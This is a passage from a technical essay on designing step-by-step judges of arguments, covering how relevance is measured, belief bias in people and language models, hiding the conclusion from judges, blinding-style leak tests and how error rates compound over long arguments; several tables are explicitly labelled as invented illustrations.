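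Bogdan and colleagues also looked for links between pairs of sentences, which is closer to what a program needs for tracing. One method measures how much more likely a later sentence becomes when the earlier one is present. Another stops the model from attending to the earlier sentence and measures the effect on its predictions for each later one. The results correlated positively in 19 of the 20 pieces of reasoning, but the average correlation was only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Bogdan and colleagues consider this substantial, because the methods capture partly different effects and one of them is noisy. Still, it gives little assurance that either method can reliably map which steps depend on which.

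These methods measure how much a sentence influences the model's answer, not how well it supports that answer, so a misleading sentence that pulls the model towards a wrong answer gets a high score. They also need many reruns. The average piece of reasoning had 144 sentences, so 100 reruns for each would make about 14,400. Human arguments can't be tested this way, because a person can't be rerun. The studies are therefore useful here mainly as a warning that which steps count as important depends heavily on how one removes a step and what one lets the model regenerate afterwards.

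### Measures that use the final answer

Several measures of a step's usefulness are defined in terms of a final answer, but not always the same one. The utility that Lee and Hockenmaier describe depends on the *correct* answer, which may differ from the argument's conclusion. They distinguish two interpretations of utility. In the first, a step is useful if it belongs to a correct solution. In their example, a player has to make 24 from 5, 7, 6 and 4. One solution is 5 + 7 = 12, then 12 − 6 = 6, then 6 × 4 = 24, so the step 5 + 7 = 12 is useful. A designer who checks against only this solution will miss useful steps from other solutions, such as 6 − 4 = 2, which is part of (5 + 7) × (6 − 4) = 24.

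In the second reading, a step's utility depends on the chance of reaching the correct answer from there. We can estimate this chance by having a model finish the solution many times, which requires the correct answer but no human labels. When people oversee hard arguments, nobody has the correct answer, but a model can learn to estimate utility on problems with known answers and then score steps in new problems without one. Such a model in effect judges relevance without seeing the conclusion.

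A judge of relevance shouldn't also be used to judge validity. Lee and Hockenmaier review results for models that judge reasoning steps, all built on the same base model, and report that those trained on utility were significantly worse at recognising errors than those trained on validity. Selecting training examples by both criteria produced a strong model.

ReCEval, a method for scoring reasoning, uses the argument's own answer instead. Prasad, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *ReCEval*, call a step informative if it adds something new that helps to derive that answer, whether or not the answer is right. If s is the step and â is the argument's answer, the information gain is

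log p(â | earlier steps and s) − log p(â | earlier steps)

The probabilities come from a trained language model with limited ability to draw inferences, so a valid step can raise the probability of the answer by making it easier to reach. This avoids the problem with perfect reasoners. Computing the measure still requires knowing the conclusion, which is â.

The report of rising nitrate shows how the measures differ. The table uses the judge's probabilities for the well, 0.30 before the report and 0.56 after it, in place of the model's. It compares an argument that the well exceeds the limit in wet months with an argument that it doesn't.

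| Measure | Argument says it exceeds the limit | Argument says it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the probability of a breach | +0.26 | +0.26 |
| Divergence, as in Bogdan and colleagues | 0.20 bits | 0.20 bits |
| Utility, if the well really does exceed the limit | +0.26 | +0.26 |
| Utility, if it really doesn't | −0.26 | −0.26 |
| Information gain, as in Prasad and colleagues | +0.91 bits | −0.68 bits |

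Only the information gain changes with the side the argument takes. Utility changes with the facts about the well, which may be unknown to both the judge and the arguer. The first two measures are the same in every case, and a judge who sees only the question could estimate the first one directly. These two measures show that the report matters, but not whether it helps the argument.

Judging relevance isn't easy even with the conclusion. Prasad and colleagues planted faults in explanations of science questions and measured how well their scores tracked the faults, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation. For an added sentence unrelated to the problem, information gain reached 0.67, while the best earlier measure, based on text similarity, reached 0.54. For a step that paraphrased another, the figures were 0.68 and 0.64. For word-for-word repetition, the earlier measures did better (0.83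 against 0.66). It makes sense that spotting repetition doesn't require the conclusion, since the earlier steps are enough.

Some irrelevant steps are also obvious from the question. In one of Prasad and colleagues' examples, the question is what keeps the Moon orbiting Earth, and a model's first step infers that the Moon and Earth are planets. The step is wrong about the Moon, but it also doesn't help, and a judge can see that without knowing that the answer is Earth's gravity. In another example, about summer in the northern hemisphere, the third step is correct but makes no progress beyond the second. To see this, a judge needs to know what the second step achieved.

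The measures disagree most about sentences in which a model corrects itself. Lee and Hockenmaier expect existing metrics to give low utility to a wrong step followed by a remark such as "Wait, this reasoning is not correct", partly because the text has little to do with the final answer. Bogdan and colleagues found that such sentences are among the most influential. A judge who can't see the conclusion should probably treat such a remark as relevant if it withdraws a relevant claim.

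### Judges who have the question and the earlier steps

The most direct evidence on judges without the conclusion comes from a method called causal stepwise evaluation, or CaSE. An older dataset of model answers, REVEAL, is at most indirect evidence. Jacovi and colleagues had annotators label every step in it as relevant or irrelevant to answering the question, and told them to choose "relevant" if the information "might be helpful". This standard is about as lenient as Rule 401, and it tests relevance to the question, not to the model's answer.

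The difference would matter for an example from their pilot phase, where the question is whether a black widow would have any use for peaches. The model's reasoning is that a black widow is a spider and peaches are a fruit, so the spider would have a use for them. The fact that a black widow is a spider is relevant to the question, but if anything it is a reason to answer no. An annotator looking for support for the model's answer might therefore call it irrelevant.

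REVEAL's annotators could see the whole answer, so the dataset doesn't show how people judge relevance without knowing the conclusion. They also called 98.6% of the 3,360 steps relevant, which leaves only about 47 irrelevant steps to learn from. Every model that Jacovi and colleagues tested on the task predicted the majority label, and their paper omits the scores. Even with the whole answer visible, disagreement about relevance was a factor in 23% of 52 logical steps from a separate set of answers with low agreement.

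In CaSE, the judge sees neither the later steps nor the final answer. Do, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?*, write the verdict on step k as

Eval<sub>aspect</sub>(Step<sub>k</sub> | Q, C<sub><k</sub>)

where Q is the question and C<sub><k</sub> is the list of steps before step k. The aspect is one of two things. A step is relevant if it is well grounded in the question and addresses a necessary part of the solution. It is coherent if it follows logically from the earlier steps. They expected judges who see the whole solution to suffer from hindsight, which might make a step seem more coherent than it was or hide an early flaw.

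Their definition of relevance is stricter than Rule 401's. A judge can use the question to check whether a step is grounded in it. But to know whether the step addresses a *necessary* part of the solution, the judge must know roughly what a solution requires, which in practice means being able to solve much of the problem. That is realistic for school mathematics, but much less so for arguments beyond the judge's ability.

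Do and colleagues took 100 solutions from each of two existing datasets, half of them with errors, and recruited six experts in mathematics education to label each step as relevant or not and coherent or not. Three labelled MRa-GSM8K, which has grade-school word problems, and three labelled MRa-MATH, which has harder ones. The correctness labels came from the existing datasets. Seven language models, from the small Phi-3.5-mini to GPT-4o, then judged the steps twice, once with only the question and the earlier steps and once with the whole solution. The table gives the share of verdicts that agreed with the human labels, averaged over the seven models.

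| Verdict | MRa-GSM8K, whole solution | MRa-GSM8K, earlier steps only | MRa-MATH, whole solution | MRa-MATH, earlier steps only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 71% | 91% | 74% | 91% |
| Coherence | 88% | 88% | 82% | 84% |
| Relevance | 87% | 88% | 83% | 85% |

The judges assessed relevance about as well without the rest of the solution as with it, as one would expect if the question is enough. The small gain from the shorter context on MRa-MATH came almost entirely from Phi-3.5-mini and Llama 3 8B. The average for the other five models barely changed (83.9% and 84.1%), and two of them did slightly worse.

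Besides seeing the later steps, the judges with the whole solution scored all the steps together and used a "best-of-N" strategy with N = 8, while the other judges scored one step at a time. The large gain in correctness may therefore come mostly from the narrower task. If scoring one step at a time helps in general, it might have helped with relevance too, and the loss of the later steps might have cancelled the benefit.

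The figures for coherence make that less likely. Coherence is defined by the earlier steps alone, so a judge doesn't need the later ones to assess it. Yet coherence improved by about as little as relevance did. It seems more likely that judging all the steps together especially harmed verdicts on correctness, and that neither change made much difference to verdicts on coherence or relevance.

If most steps are relevant, a judge can also agree with the labels most of the time by approving everything, so high agreement doesn't show that it is good at finding irrelevant steps. Do and colleagues therefore also report macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on relevant and irrelevant steps. A judge that called every step relevant could not score above 0.5. Judges that saw only the earlier steps averaged 0.68 for relevance on MRa-GSM8K and 0.67 on MRa-MATH, compared with 0.65 and 0.64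 for judges that saw the whole solution. GPT-4o reached 0.74 and 0.71 with the earlier steps only. The models could therefore recognise some irrelevant steps, but they missed many or wrongly flagged many relevant ones, and seeing the conclusion didn't fix that. Current models may well do better with or without the conclusion.

Verdicts given without the conclusion seem to contain useful information. Do and colleagues looked at solutions in MRa-GSM8K with at least one invalid step. Those whose steps humans had all labelled relevant and coherent reached the right answer 52% of the time, compared with 24% for the others. Do and colleagues also had CaSE Judge 159,000 solutions by Google's Gemini, picked 1,000 in which it found every step relevant and coherent, and trained other models on them. A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way got 36.7% of its answers right, compared with 30.0% after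 training on 1,000 solutions that other researchers had chosen from the same pool for difficulty, diversity and quality. Because the selection used relevance and coherence together, the result doesn't show how much of the gain is due to relevance.

Do and colleagues write that the mathematics educators labelled every step according to detailed guidelines, but do not say whether the later steps were hidden from them. If the educators saw whole solutions, their labels may contain the hindsight that CaSE is meant to avoid. They might have labelled a promising step irrelevant because it led nowhere, and a judge who reasonably called it relevant from the question and the earlier steps would be marked wrong. The reported agreement would then understate how well the judges did at judging without the later steps. To test for hindsight, annotators could label the same steps twice, once before and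 once after reading the rest of the solution.

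## Keeping the conclusion hidden and checking that it stays hidden

Annotators who knew how a solution ended would probably label some of its steps differently. People judge an inference partly by whether they believe what it claims, and one series of experiments found that this effect was large.

### Belief bias in people

Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, asked students whether a statement followed from what they had read. The material contained a syllogism, which is an argument with two premises and one claim. One of the syllogisms amounts to this:

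1. No addictive things are cheap.
2. Some cigarettes are cheap.
3. So some addictive things are not cigarettes.

The claim is true but doesn't follow from the premises. If expensive cigarettes were the only addictive things, both premises could hold and the claim would be false. The premises do imply that some cigarettes are not addictive, which most people don't believe. The students had to treat the premises as true and accept only claims that necessarily followed. The table shows the percentage of claims they accepted.

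| Experiment | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (24 students) | 92 | 46 | 92 | 8 |
| 2 (64 students) | 86 | 62 | 66 | 13 |
| 3 (32 students) | 91 | 53 | 67 | 6 |

In the first experiment, the students accepted believable claims equally often whether or not the claims followed. Validity mattered mostly when the claim was hard to believe. Believability thus caused errors in both directions, as students accepted at least 66% of the believable claims that did not follow and rejected up to 54% of the unbelievable claims that did.

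In *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, Newstead, Pollard and colleagues describe two main explanations of belief bias. People may check the logic only when they doubt the claim, or they may misunderstand what it means for a claim to follow necessarily. If they misunderstand, clearer instructions should help. But when Evans and colleagues stressed logical necessity more strongly in their third experiment, the students still accepted two thirds of the invalid but believable claims.

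Reading order may matter too. *Belief Bias, Logical Reasoning and Presentation Order on the Syllogistic Evaluation Task* reports that, in the 1983 experiments, students who referred to the claim first were more influenced by belief, while those who referred to the premises first reasoned better. A designer could therefore show the premises first, although these students chose where to start, so the better reasoners may simply have preferred to start with the premises.

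A syllogism has only one step, so its claim is also its conclusion. A step judge always sees the claim, so these experiments mainly show a bias that hiding the conclusion does not remove. For example, someone who thinks well water is generally safe may readily accept "the sample was within the limit" without knowing the argument's conclusion.

### Belief bias in language models

Strong models seem mostly free of this bias on simple syllogisms. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms, some with nonsense words such as "blargs". On average, accuracy was 10.8 percentage points higher when logic and belief agreed than when they conflicted. The gap was under 2 points for four of the best models.

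The average is hard to interpret because Poddar and colleagues count nonsense claims as unbelievable. Their totals imply that 64 of the 82 syllogisms in which logic and belief "agree" are invalid, and that 58 of the 78 in which they conflict are valid. A model that rejected every syllogism would therefore show a gap of about 52 points even if belief had no influence on it. Llama 3.2 3B, which had the largest gap (46.9 points), came close to this, accepting only 16% of the valid syllogisms. The small gaps of the best models are more convincing because those models got nearly everything right.

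Results are less reassuring on harder tasks. *DERELAB* (2026) tested whether models revise their beliefs when new evidence goes against them, and found significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type. Extended thinking reduced the bias. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that models trained to score single reasoning steps often give high scores to steps that are plausible but wrong. It attributes this partly to training data in which sound steps outnumber flawed ones, so a general tendency to approve steps may explain some of these errors.

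A judge may also favour an answer of its own before it reads the steps. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured how strongly small models favoured an answer before reasoning about it. The stronger the preference, the more likely the reasoning was to support the same answer. They studied models that write reasoning, but a model that judges someone else's steps may have the same problem. Hiding the arguer's conclusion doesn't help with this. Hiding the question would help, but then the judge couldn't assess whether a step is relevant to it.

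### Judges who see the answer

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence on model judges in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*. They collected 237 step-by-step solutions to 79 difficult physics questions. Of these, 130 were sound, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 reached the right answer despite a false step. Eight models then looked for the first false step in each solution, with or without a reference answer that the prompt described as known to be correct.

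In one experiment, Yeadon and colleagues replaced the reference answer with the solution's own wrong answer and still described it as correct. Fable 5, the best judge without a reference answer, found fault with 83% of these flawed solutions when it had no reference, but only 19% when it had the false one. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rate fell from 84% to 27%. Across the seven models in this experiment, it fell by 39 percentage points.

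The models even dropped correct objections. In 177 cases, a model without a reference answer had correctly identified the first false step. After seeing the false reference, the models passed the whole solution in 98 of these cases, compared with 2 after seeing the true answer.

When Yeadon and colleagues did the opposite and presented a wrong answer as correct, the rate at which models flagged sound solutions as faulty rose by 58 percentage points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the model placed the supposed error in a step in the middle of the solution. A reader of these verdicts would see objections to specific steps, with no sign that the mismatch in the answers had prompted them.

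Seeing an arguer's conclusion probably has a weaker effect than being told that the conclusion is correct. The models without a reference could still see the answer at the end of each solution, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of hiding it. However, judges seem to defer to outside verdicts even when they can check the facts. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a model confirmed that a database migration had moved all 200 rows, but a false note from an "expert" led it to judge the migration a failure anyway.

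Yeadon and colleagues hid the later steps and got slightly worse results. The average of the models' success rates on sound and flawed solutions was 61.4% when they judged one step at a time, compared with 63.7% when they saw the whole solution. They also missed more of the flawed solutions when the later steps were hidden (42% against 38%). Seeing the final answer may have helped them. But hiding the later steps also meant judging each step separately, which lets false rejections add up, so the effect of hiding the conclusion is unclear. Do and colleagues found better verdicts on correctness with the later steps hidden, but they also changed several things at once.

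### When seeing the answer helps

A trusted answer makes it much easier to tell that an argument has gone wrong somewhere. With the true reference answer, the models caught 30 percentage points more of the solutions with wrong answers. Qwen3-32B, which did little better than chance without it, caught 96% of them, nearly as many as Fable 5. If a solution's answer differs from the reference, the solution must contain an error, and a judge can know this without reading any of the steps.

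There is no sign that knowing the right answer helped the models check the reasoning in solutions that reached it. For the 24 solutions with a right answer and a false step, the true reference lowered the detection rate by 8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 20 points to a rise of 3. The set is small, and most of these errors didn't affect the main argument.

Seeing the true answer may still help a judge decide where to look. With it, the models named the right step in 38% of all flawed solutions, up from 26%. Some of this increase came from the models flagging more solutions, but part of it remained after Yeadon and colleagues corrected for lucky hits.

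Full reference solutions can help more than bare answers. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) found that a model without a reference solution or marking scheme overrated weak proofs by 1.7 points on average. In the 20 cases where the reference made the most difference, 80% of the proofs were polished but had fundamental errors. A judge that can't solve the problem has trouble telling how much progress a proof has made. *RefGrader* (2025) also reports that models grade substantially better when they work in several stages with reference solutions.

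These graders needed to assess progress, which is closer to relevance than to validity. They also had a trusted solution. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) points out that no such solution exists for most real uses, such as the peer review of new theorems. The only conclusion available to a judge of a new argument is the arguer's own, which may be what is in doubt.

It is reasonable for a judge to use a trusted answer. In Yeadon and colleagues' data, only 24 of the 154 solutions with right answers contained a false step, so a right answer is a good reason to expect sound reasoning. But if the judge passed the steps because the conclusion looked right, using those verdicts to support the conclusion counts the same evidence twice. A designer who has a trusted answer can compare it with the conclusion separately and, if the two differ, assign more judges to the argument without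 telling them why.

### How the conclusion leaks

Removing the conclusion from the judge's instructions is easy, but the rest of the context may still reveal it. The table lists five ways this can happen in the well argument, with a possible remedy for each.

| Leak | Example | Remedy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last step states the conclusion | "Do not approve the well before testing it in a wet month" | Show several possible claims and ask which of them follow | Someone has to write plausible alternatives |
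| The question implies it | "Why should the authority wait?" | Ask "should the authority approve the well?" | The judge may still have an opinion |
| The premises all point one way | Dry weather, and nitrate that rises after rain | Mix in steps from an argument for the other side | More steps to judge |
| A definition fits only one conclusion | A "wet month" is one in which "earlier readings are unreliable" | Fix the definitions before anyone argues | They may not cover every term |
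| One judge sees several steps | Both steps about the sample | Use a new judge for each step | Many more judges |

Steps before the last can also state the conclusion. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, gave a model the right answer and asked it to write reasoning that reached it. The model tended to state the answer early and justify it afterwards. An arguer who starts from a conclusion may do the same, so a designer should search every step for the conclusion.

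Using a new judge for each step is easy when the judges are models, because the designer can start a fresh copy. It is harder with people. At the seven or eight judges per step that Ought used, an argument with 50 steps would need about 375 people if nobody judged more than one step. Ought excluded judges who reported having seen other parts of an argument, but this relies on judges noticing the connection and mentioning it.

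Another remedy is to replace names with neutral ones. If the judge reads about "substance X" and "site A", it has fewer clues for guessing the conclusion and fewer beliefs that could interfere. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a system that reduces syllogisms to their abstract structure, which made verdicts on validity much less dependent on content while keeping accuracy high. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) used a small model to translate syllogisms into formulas and a theorem prover to check them, but notes as a limitation that such translations may not capture ordinary language properly.

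Neutral names also remove useful knowledge. A judge who reads that a sample contained 12 mg/L of substance X, against a limit of 50 mg/L, can compare the numbers, but only one who knows that X is nitrate could ask whether the laboratory reported the concentration as nitrogen. A designer could give the neutral version to one judge and the original to another. If their verdicts differ, either knowledge of the subject has revealed a real problem or belief has distorted a verdict, and someone has to read the step to find out which.

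One can also replace only the words that identify a side. The name of the company that owns the well might suggest a conclusion but is irrelevant to the chemistry, so "the owner" could replace it.

### A leak test

A designer can check whether these measures work by asking judges to guess the conclusion. Suppose 60 judges each see one step. Half of the steps come from an argument for approving the well and half from an argument for waiting, and each judge guesses which. If 39 judges (65%) guess correctly, the result is 30% of the way from chance (50%) to a perfect score (100%). One would expect the same result if 18 judges knew the conclusion and the other 42 tossed a coin.

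The standard error of the share, if everyone is guessing, is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 60) ≈ 0.065

so 65% is 0.15 / 0.065 ≈ 2.3 standard errors above chance. Luck alone would produce a result at least this high in between 1% and 2% of such tests. There is probably a leak, but its size is uncertain. A 95% interval runs from about 6% to 54% of the way to certainty, and the designer would need around 350 judges to narrow this to 10 points on either side.

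With k equally likely options, the formula is (p − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k), where p is the share of correct guesses. If "reject the well" were a third option, 65% would be almost halfway from chance to certainty.

Clinical trials use similar measures, because patients and doctors who know which patients received the real treatment may report the results differently. *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials* (Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang, 2025) compares the main ones. Bang's index is the share of right guesses minus the share of wrong guesses in one group of patients. If "don't know" isn't an option, this equals 2p − 1, where p is the share of right guesses, so 65% right guesses gives an index of 0.30.

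Researchers often consider blinding successful if the index is below 0.2 or 0.3. *Between-group differences in resting-state functional connectivity within the brain's extended triple-network* accepts values up to 0.30, so the leak in the example would just pass. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues call such thresholds ad hoc and advise against relying on them too heavily. They prefer to report the estimate with its confidence interval.

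Bang's index can mislead when most people would make the same guess anyway. Suppose the 39 right guesses consist of the following:

- Of the 30 judges who saw steps from the argument for waiting, 27 guess "wait".
- Of the 30 judges who saw steps from the argument for approval, 12 guess "approve" and 18 guess "wait".

The index is 0.80 for the first group and −0.20 for the second. Most judges in both groups expected the argument to recommend waiting, so the first figure alone can make a leak look more serious than it is. *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* (Petroff, Bacak and colleagues, 2024) proposes comparing the same guess in both groups. This second index is 27/30 − 18/30 = 0.30. In an acupuncture trial the paper discusses, 75% of patients who received real acupuncture and 80% of those who received the sham version believed their treatment was real. The patients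 had strong expectations, but their guesses did not depend on the treatment they had received.

If a designer has only one argument to test, and so no second group, another set of judges could guess the conclusion from the question alone. If 85% of them guess "wait", and 90% of the judges who see a step guess the same, the step leaks little.

Petroff and colleagues also recommend leaving out "don't know" as an answer option. In one trial they describe, 29% of patients at one site chose it and 72% at another, a difference they attribute to how staff and patients interacted. *Dual-Wavelength Laser Therapy for Painful Diabetic Peripheral Neuropathy* describes a trial that required a guess and asked for the reason. Reasons could help a designer find the leak, but they aren't fully reliable, since some of Petroff and colleagues' patients said they had definite information when they were only guessing.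 *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that model judges rarely acknowledge the cues that change their verdicts, so asking a model whether the conclusion influenced it can't replace a test.

People can guess correctly even when the answer has been properly hidden. Patients who get better may reasonably infer that they received the real drug, which is why Petroff and colleagues want trials to ask patients for their guesses before the treatment has had time to work. A step judge who knows the question can likewise infer from the rise in nitrate that the authority should wait, and the only way to prevent this is to hide the evidence. But the first step of the argument about the well favours approval, so even a good guesser who sees only that step will probably guess the wrong conclusion.

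A conclusion that judges infer can still bias their verdicts, so the designer also needs to measure that effect. One way is to imitate Yeadon and colleagues by telling some judges that the argument ends in approval and others that it ends in a delay, then comparing their verdicts on the same step. If the verdicts don't differ, guessing the conclusion is probably harmless. If 30% of judges knew the conclusion, and knowing it had as strong an effect as the false reference answers did, the detection rate for flawed arguments would fall by about 12 points. The real effect is probably smaller, because judges would trust a guess less than an answer described as correct.

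Asking judges to guess the conclusion before they give their verdict would make them think about it when they otherwise might not. The designer should therefore ask for the guess afterwards, or use separate judges for the leak test.

### Disclosure in stages

The conclusion can be revealed later. In forensic science, the psychologist Itiel Dror and colleagues developed linear sequential unmasking, a procedure in which examiners receive information in a fixed order and study the evidence from the crime before seeing anything about the suspect. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* gives the example of a handwriting expert, who should examine the disputed document before seeing the suspect's handwriting, because otherwise they may look for features that match it.

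The FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the 2004 Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer, partly because it reasoned backwards from the suspect. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI's laboratory later put more emphasis on a linear approach, at least partly in response to an official report on circular reasoning in the case.

The expanded version of the procedure first excludes anything irrelevant to the examiner's task, such as a confession when the task is to compare fingerprints. It then ranks what remains by three criteria:

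- Biasing power: less biasing information comes first.
- Objectivity: a photograph comes before someone's description.
- Relevance: essential information comes before less important details.

The criteria can conflict because the same information can be both relevant and biasing. *Operation makalu air crash* applies them to identifying victims by their teeth. An examiner needs the missing person's dental records to make a match, but an examiner who already knows that this person had a gap between the front teeth may be inclined to find one.

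Several studies have measured the bias that the procedure is meant to reduce. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an early experiment in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgements after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review in which 29 studies from 14 forensic disciplines found effects of confirmation bias. These figures are evidence of the problem, but they don't measure how much of it sequential unmasking removes.

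*Science, evidence, law, and justice* reports that Bill Thompson modelled the forensic decision process and found that irrelevant information can markedly raise the risk of convicting an innocent person if it lowers the examiner's threshold for declaring a match. His analysis goes against the view of critics who say that context makes decisions more accurate. They argue that a confession is evidence of guilt, so an examiner who takes it into account may be right more often. Context can also lead to double counting. A jury that hears about both the confession and a match that depended on it may treat them as independent evidence. The same double counting can occur when step verdicts depend on the conclusion.

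For a step judge, the sequence could look like this:

1. The judge sees the premises and any definitions, then the claim, and records a verdict on validity.
2. It sees the question and records whether the step is relevant to it.
3. It sees the conclusion and the rest of the argument, and may add objections. Its earlier verdicts stay on record.

If the question contains premises, as in a word problem, the designer can supply those separately in the first stage.

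Yeadon and colleagues tested something close to the third stage. Each model first gave a verdict without a reference answer, then saw the true answer and could revise. The models named the first false step in 42% of flawed solutions, slightly more than when they had the answer from the start (38%). Revealing the answer also led them to withdraw objections more often than asking them to reconsider did. The withdrawal rate was 41 points higher for sound solutions, where the objections were wrong, and 19 points higher for solutions with a right answer but a false step, where an objection was justified.

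So it makes sense to let the third stage add objections but not erase them. A new objection can go to a fresh judge who doesn't know the conclusion. Suppose a judge learns that the well argument ends in a delay, returns to the first step and asks whether the laboratory measured nitrate or nitrogen. The fresh judge can check this against the laboratory's report. If the judge instead objects only that the sample can't have been within the limit because the well needs more tests, the fresh judge will find nothing in the premises to support the objection.

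## Testing whether the judge has enough context

Giving the judge few premises and hiding the conclusion both leave it with less information, so the designer needs to check whether it still has enough by testing it on steps whose correct verdicts are already known. Asking the judge whether it has enough context won't settle this, because it may miss a gap such as the absent unit for nitrate.

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a question's context as sufficient if it supports a plausible answer. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to say which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the context adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. This definition can be applied without knowing the right answer, so it also works for step judges. Their context is sufficient if it settles whether the step is sound.

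*ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) gives a calculable version. It uses medical scores, in which a patient meets a criterion if the points for various conditions add up to at least a threshold T. If some conditions are unknown, the total lies between a minimum S<sub>min</sub> and a maximum S<sub>max</sub>. The verdict is settled if S<sub>min</sub> ≥ T or S<sub>max</sub> < T, and open otherwise.

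The same reasoning applies to the well. If the laboratory doesn't state whether it reports nitrate or nitrate-nitrogen, a reading of 12 mg/L means either 12 or about 53 mg/L of nitrate. The limit is 50, so the judge needs to know which was reported. A reading of 8 would mean either 8 or about 35, and the judge wouldn't need to know because both are within the limit. A missing item therefore matters only if its possible values lead to different verdicts.

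### A test procedure

1. Collect sound steps from arguments that experts have checked. Include some that look wrong to a reader who doesn't know a convention.
2. Collect flawed steps of three kinds: those with a flaw that is visible from the premises, those with a flaw that shows only with a definition, and those with a flaw that shows only with a passage from much earlier in the argument.
3. Have judges assess every step at each level of context, with the same instructions and a fresh judge each time.
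4. Count false rejections and false acceptances separately, and split the false acceptances by kind of flaw.
5. Run the leak test at each level.
6. Stop adding context when neither error rate improves, or when the leak becomes too large.

A good share of the flawed steps in the test should omit a necessary condition. In *MathlibLemma* (2026), experts examined 31 model-written lemmas that they had been unable to prove and found that 25 lacked a necessary condition. It also helps to separate natural flaws from planted ones, as Mukherjee and colleagues did, because a judge that catches only planted flaws isn't ready to check real arguments.

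The designer should also record the judge's reason for each rejection. *When Verification Fails* (2026) uses the term "lucky catch" for a wrong answer that a model rejects for the wrong reason. In one test on difficult science questions, a model rejected 75 wrong answers but identified the actual error in only 19. Lucky catches can make a poor level of context look good. If adding a definition removes the judge's mistaken objection but doesn't help it find the real flaw, false acceptances rise even though the judge understands the step better.

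Some differences between levels of context will be noise. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave a small model 300 claims to check against fixed evidence. Replacing its single verdict with the majority verdict from five readings, each with the evidence in a different order, changed whether it was right on 8% of the claims. A designer should run each level more than once before believing a difference of a few points.

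The following figures are invented. They describe a test with 200 sound and 200 flawed steps, in which the judge assesses only whether each step is valid. The leak is measured on a scale from 0% (judges can only guess the conclusion) to 100% (they all know it).

| What the judge sees | Sound steps rejected (of 200) | Visible flaws accepted (of 100) | Flaws needing a definition accepted (of 50) | Flaws needing an earlier passage accepted (of 50) | Leak |
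|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premises | 20 | 10 | 40 | 44 | 10% |
| Premises and definitions | 8 | 10 | 10 | 44 | 12% |
| Premises, definitions and question | 8 | 10 | 10 | 42 | 30% |
| Premises, definitions and selected earlier passages | 10 | 11 | 10 | 19 | 20% |
| Premises, definitions and all earlier steps | 12 | 16 | 10 | 12 | 55% |

Definitions are worth adding, since they reduce both kinds of error and hardly leak the conclusion. Adding the question more than doubles the leak and barely changes the verdicts, so the designer should save it for a later stage, when the judge assesses relevance. Showing all the earlier steps exposes most of the flaws that depend on a distant passage, but it also distracts the judge from obvious flaws. Showing only selected passages keeps most of the benefit and leaks much less. Most of these differences would not show up in an overall error rate.

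The best level depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose the judge will assess 100 arguments of 20 steps each, and 100 of the 2,000 steps are flawed, with the three kinds of flaw in the same proportions as in the test. Given premises and definitions, the judge would wrongly reject 76 of the 1,900 sound steps (4%) and accept 32 of the 100 flawed ones (32%). The next table, also invented, gives each false rejection a weight of 1 and each false acceptance a weight of 1, 5 or 25.

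| What the judge sees | False acceptance costs 1 | Costs 5 | Costs 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premises | 237 | 425 | 1,365 |
| Premises and definitions | 108 | 236 | 876 |
| Premises, definitions and question | 107 | 231 | 851 |
| Premises, definitions and selected earlier passages | 115 | 195 | 595 |
| Premises, definitions and all earlier steps | 133 | 209 | 589 |

If both errors are equally bad, definitions are enough. Selected passages become worthwhile once a false acceptance is more than about 1.6 times as bad as a false rejection. Including all the earlier steps is best only above 19 times, and that advantage rests on two steps in the test, which is too little evidence to justify a leak of 55%. The result also depends on the share of flawed steps. Half the steps in the test set are flawed so that the designer can measure both errors, but most steps in a real argument are probably sound,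 which makes false rejections matter more.

### Small error rates in long arguments

An argument that needs every step passes only if the judge accepts every step. Let r be the chance that the judge rejects a sound step, a the chance that it accepts a flawed one, and n the number of steps. If the errors on different steps are independent, a sound argument passes with probability

(1 − r)ⁿ

With 5% false rejections, a sound argument of 20 steps passes only 36% of the time. With 2%, it passes 67% of the time. If one step is flawed, the judge has to accept that step wrongly and the other n − 1 rightly, so the argument passes with probability

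a(1 − r)ⁿ⁻¹

The table gives both, with a at 20%.

| False rejections per sound step | Sound argument of 20 steps passes | Sound argument of 50 steps passes | Argument of 20 steps with one flaw passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36% | 8% | 8% |
| 2% | 67% | 36% | 14% |
| 0.5% | 90% | 78% | 18% |

Fewer false rejections let more flawed arguments through, because a judge that often rejects sound steps also catches many flawed arguments by accident, by wrongly rejecting one of their sound steps.

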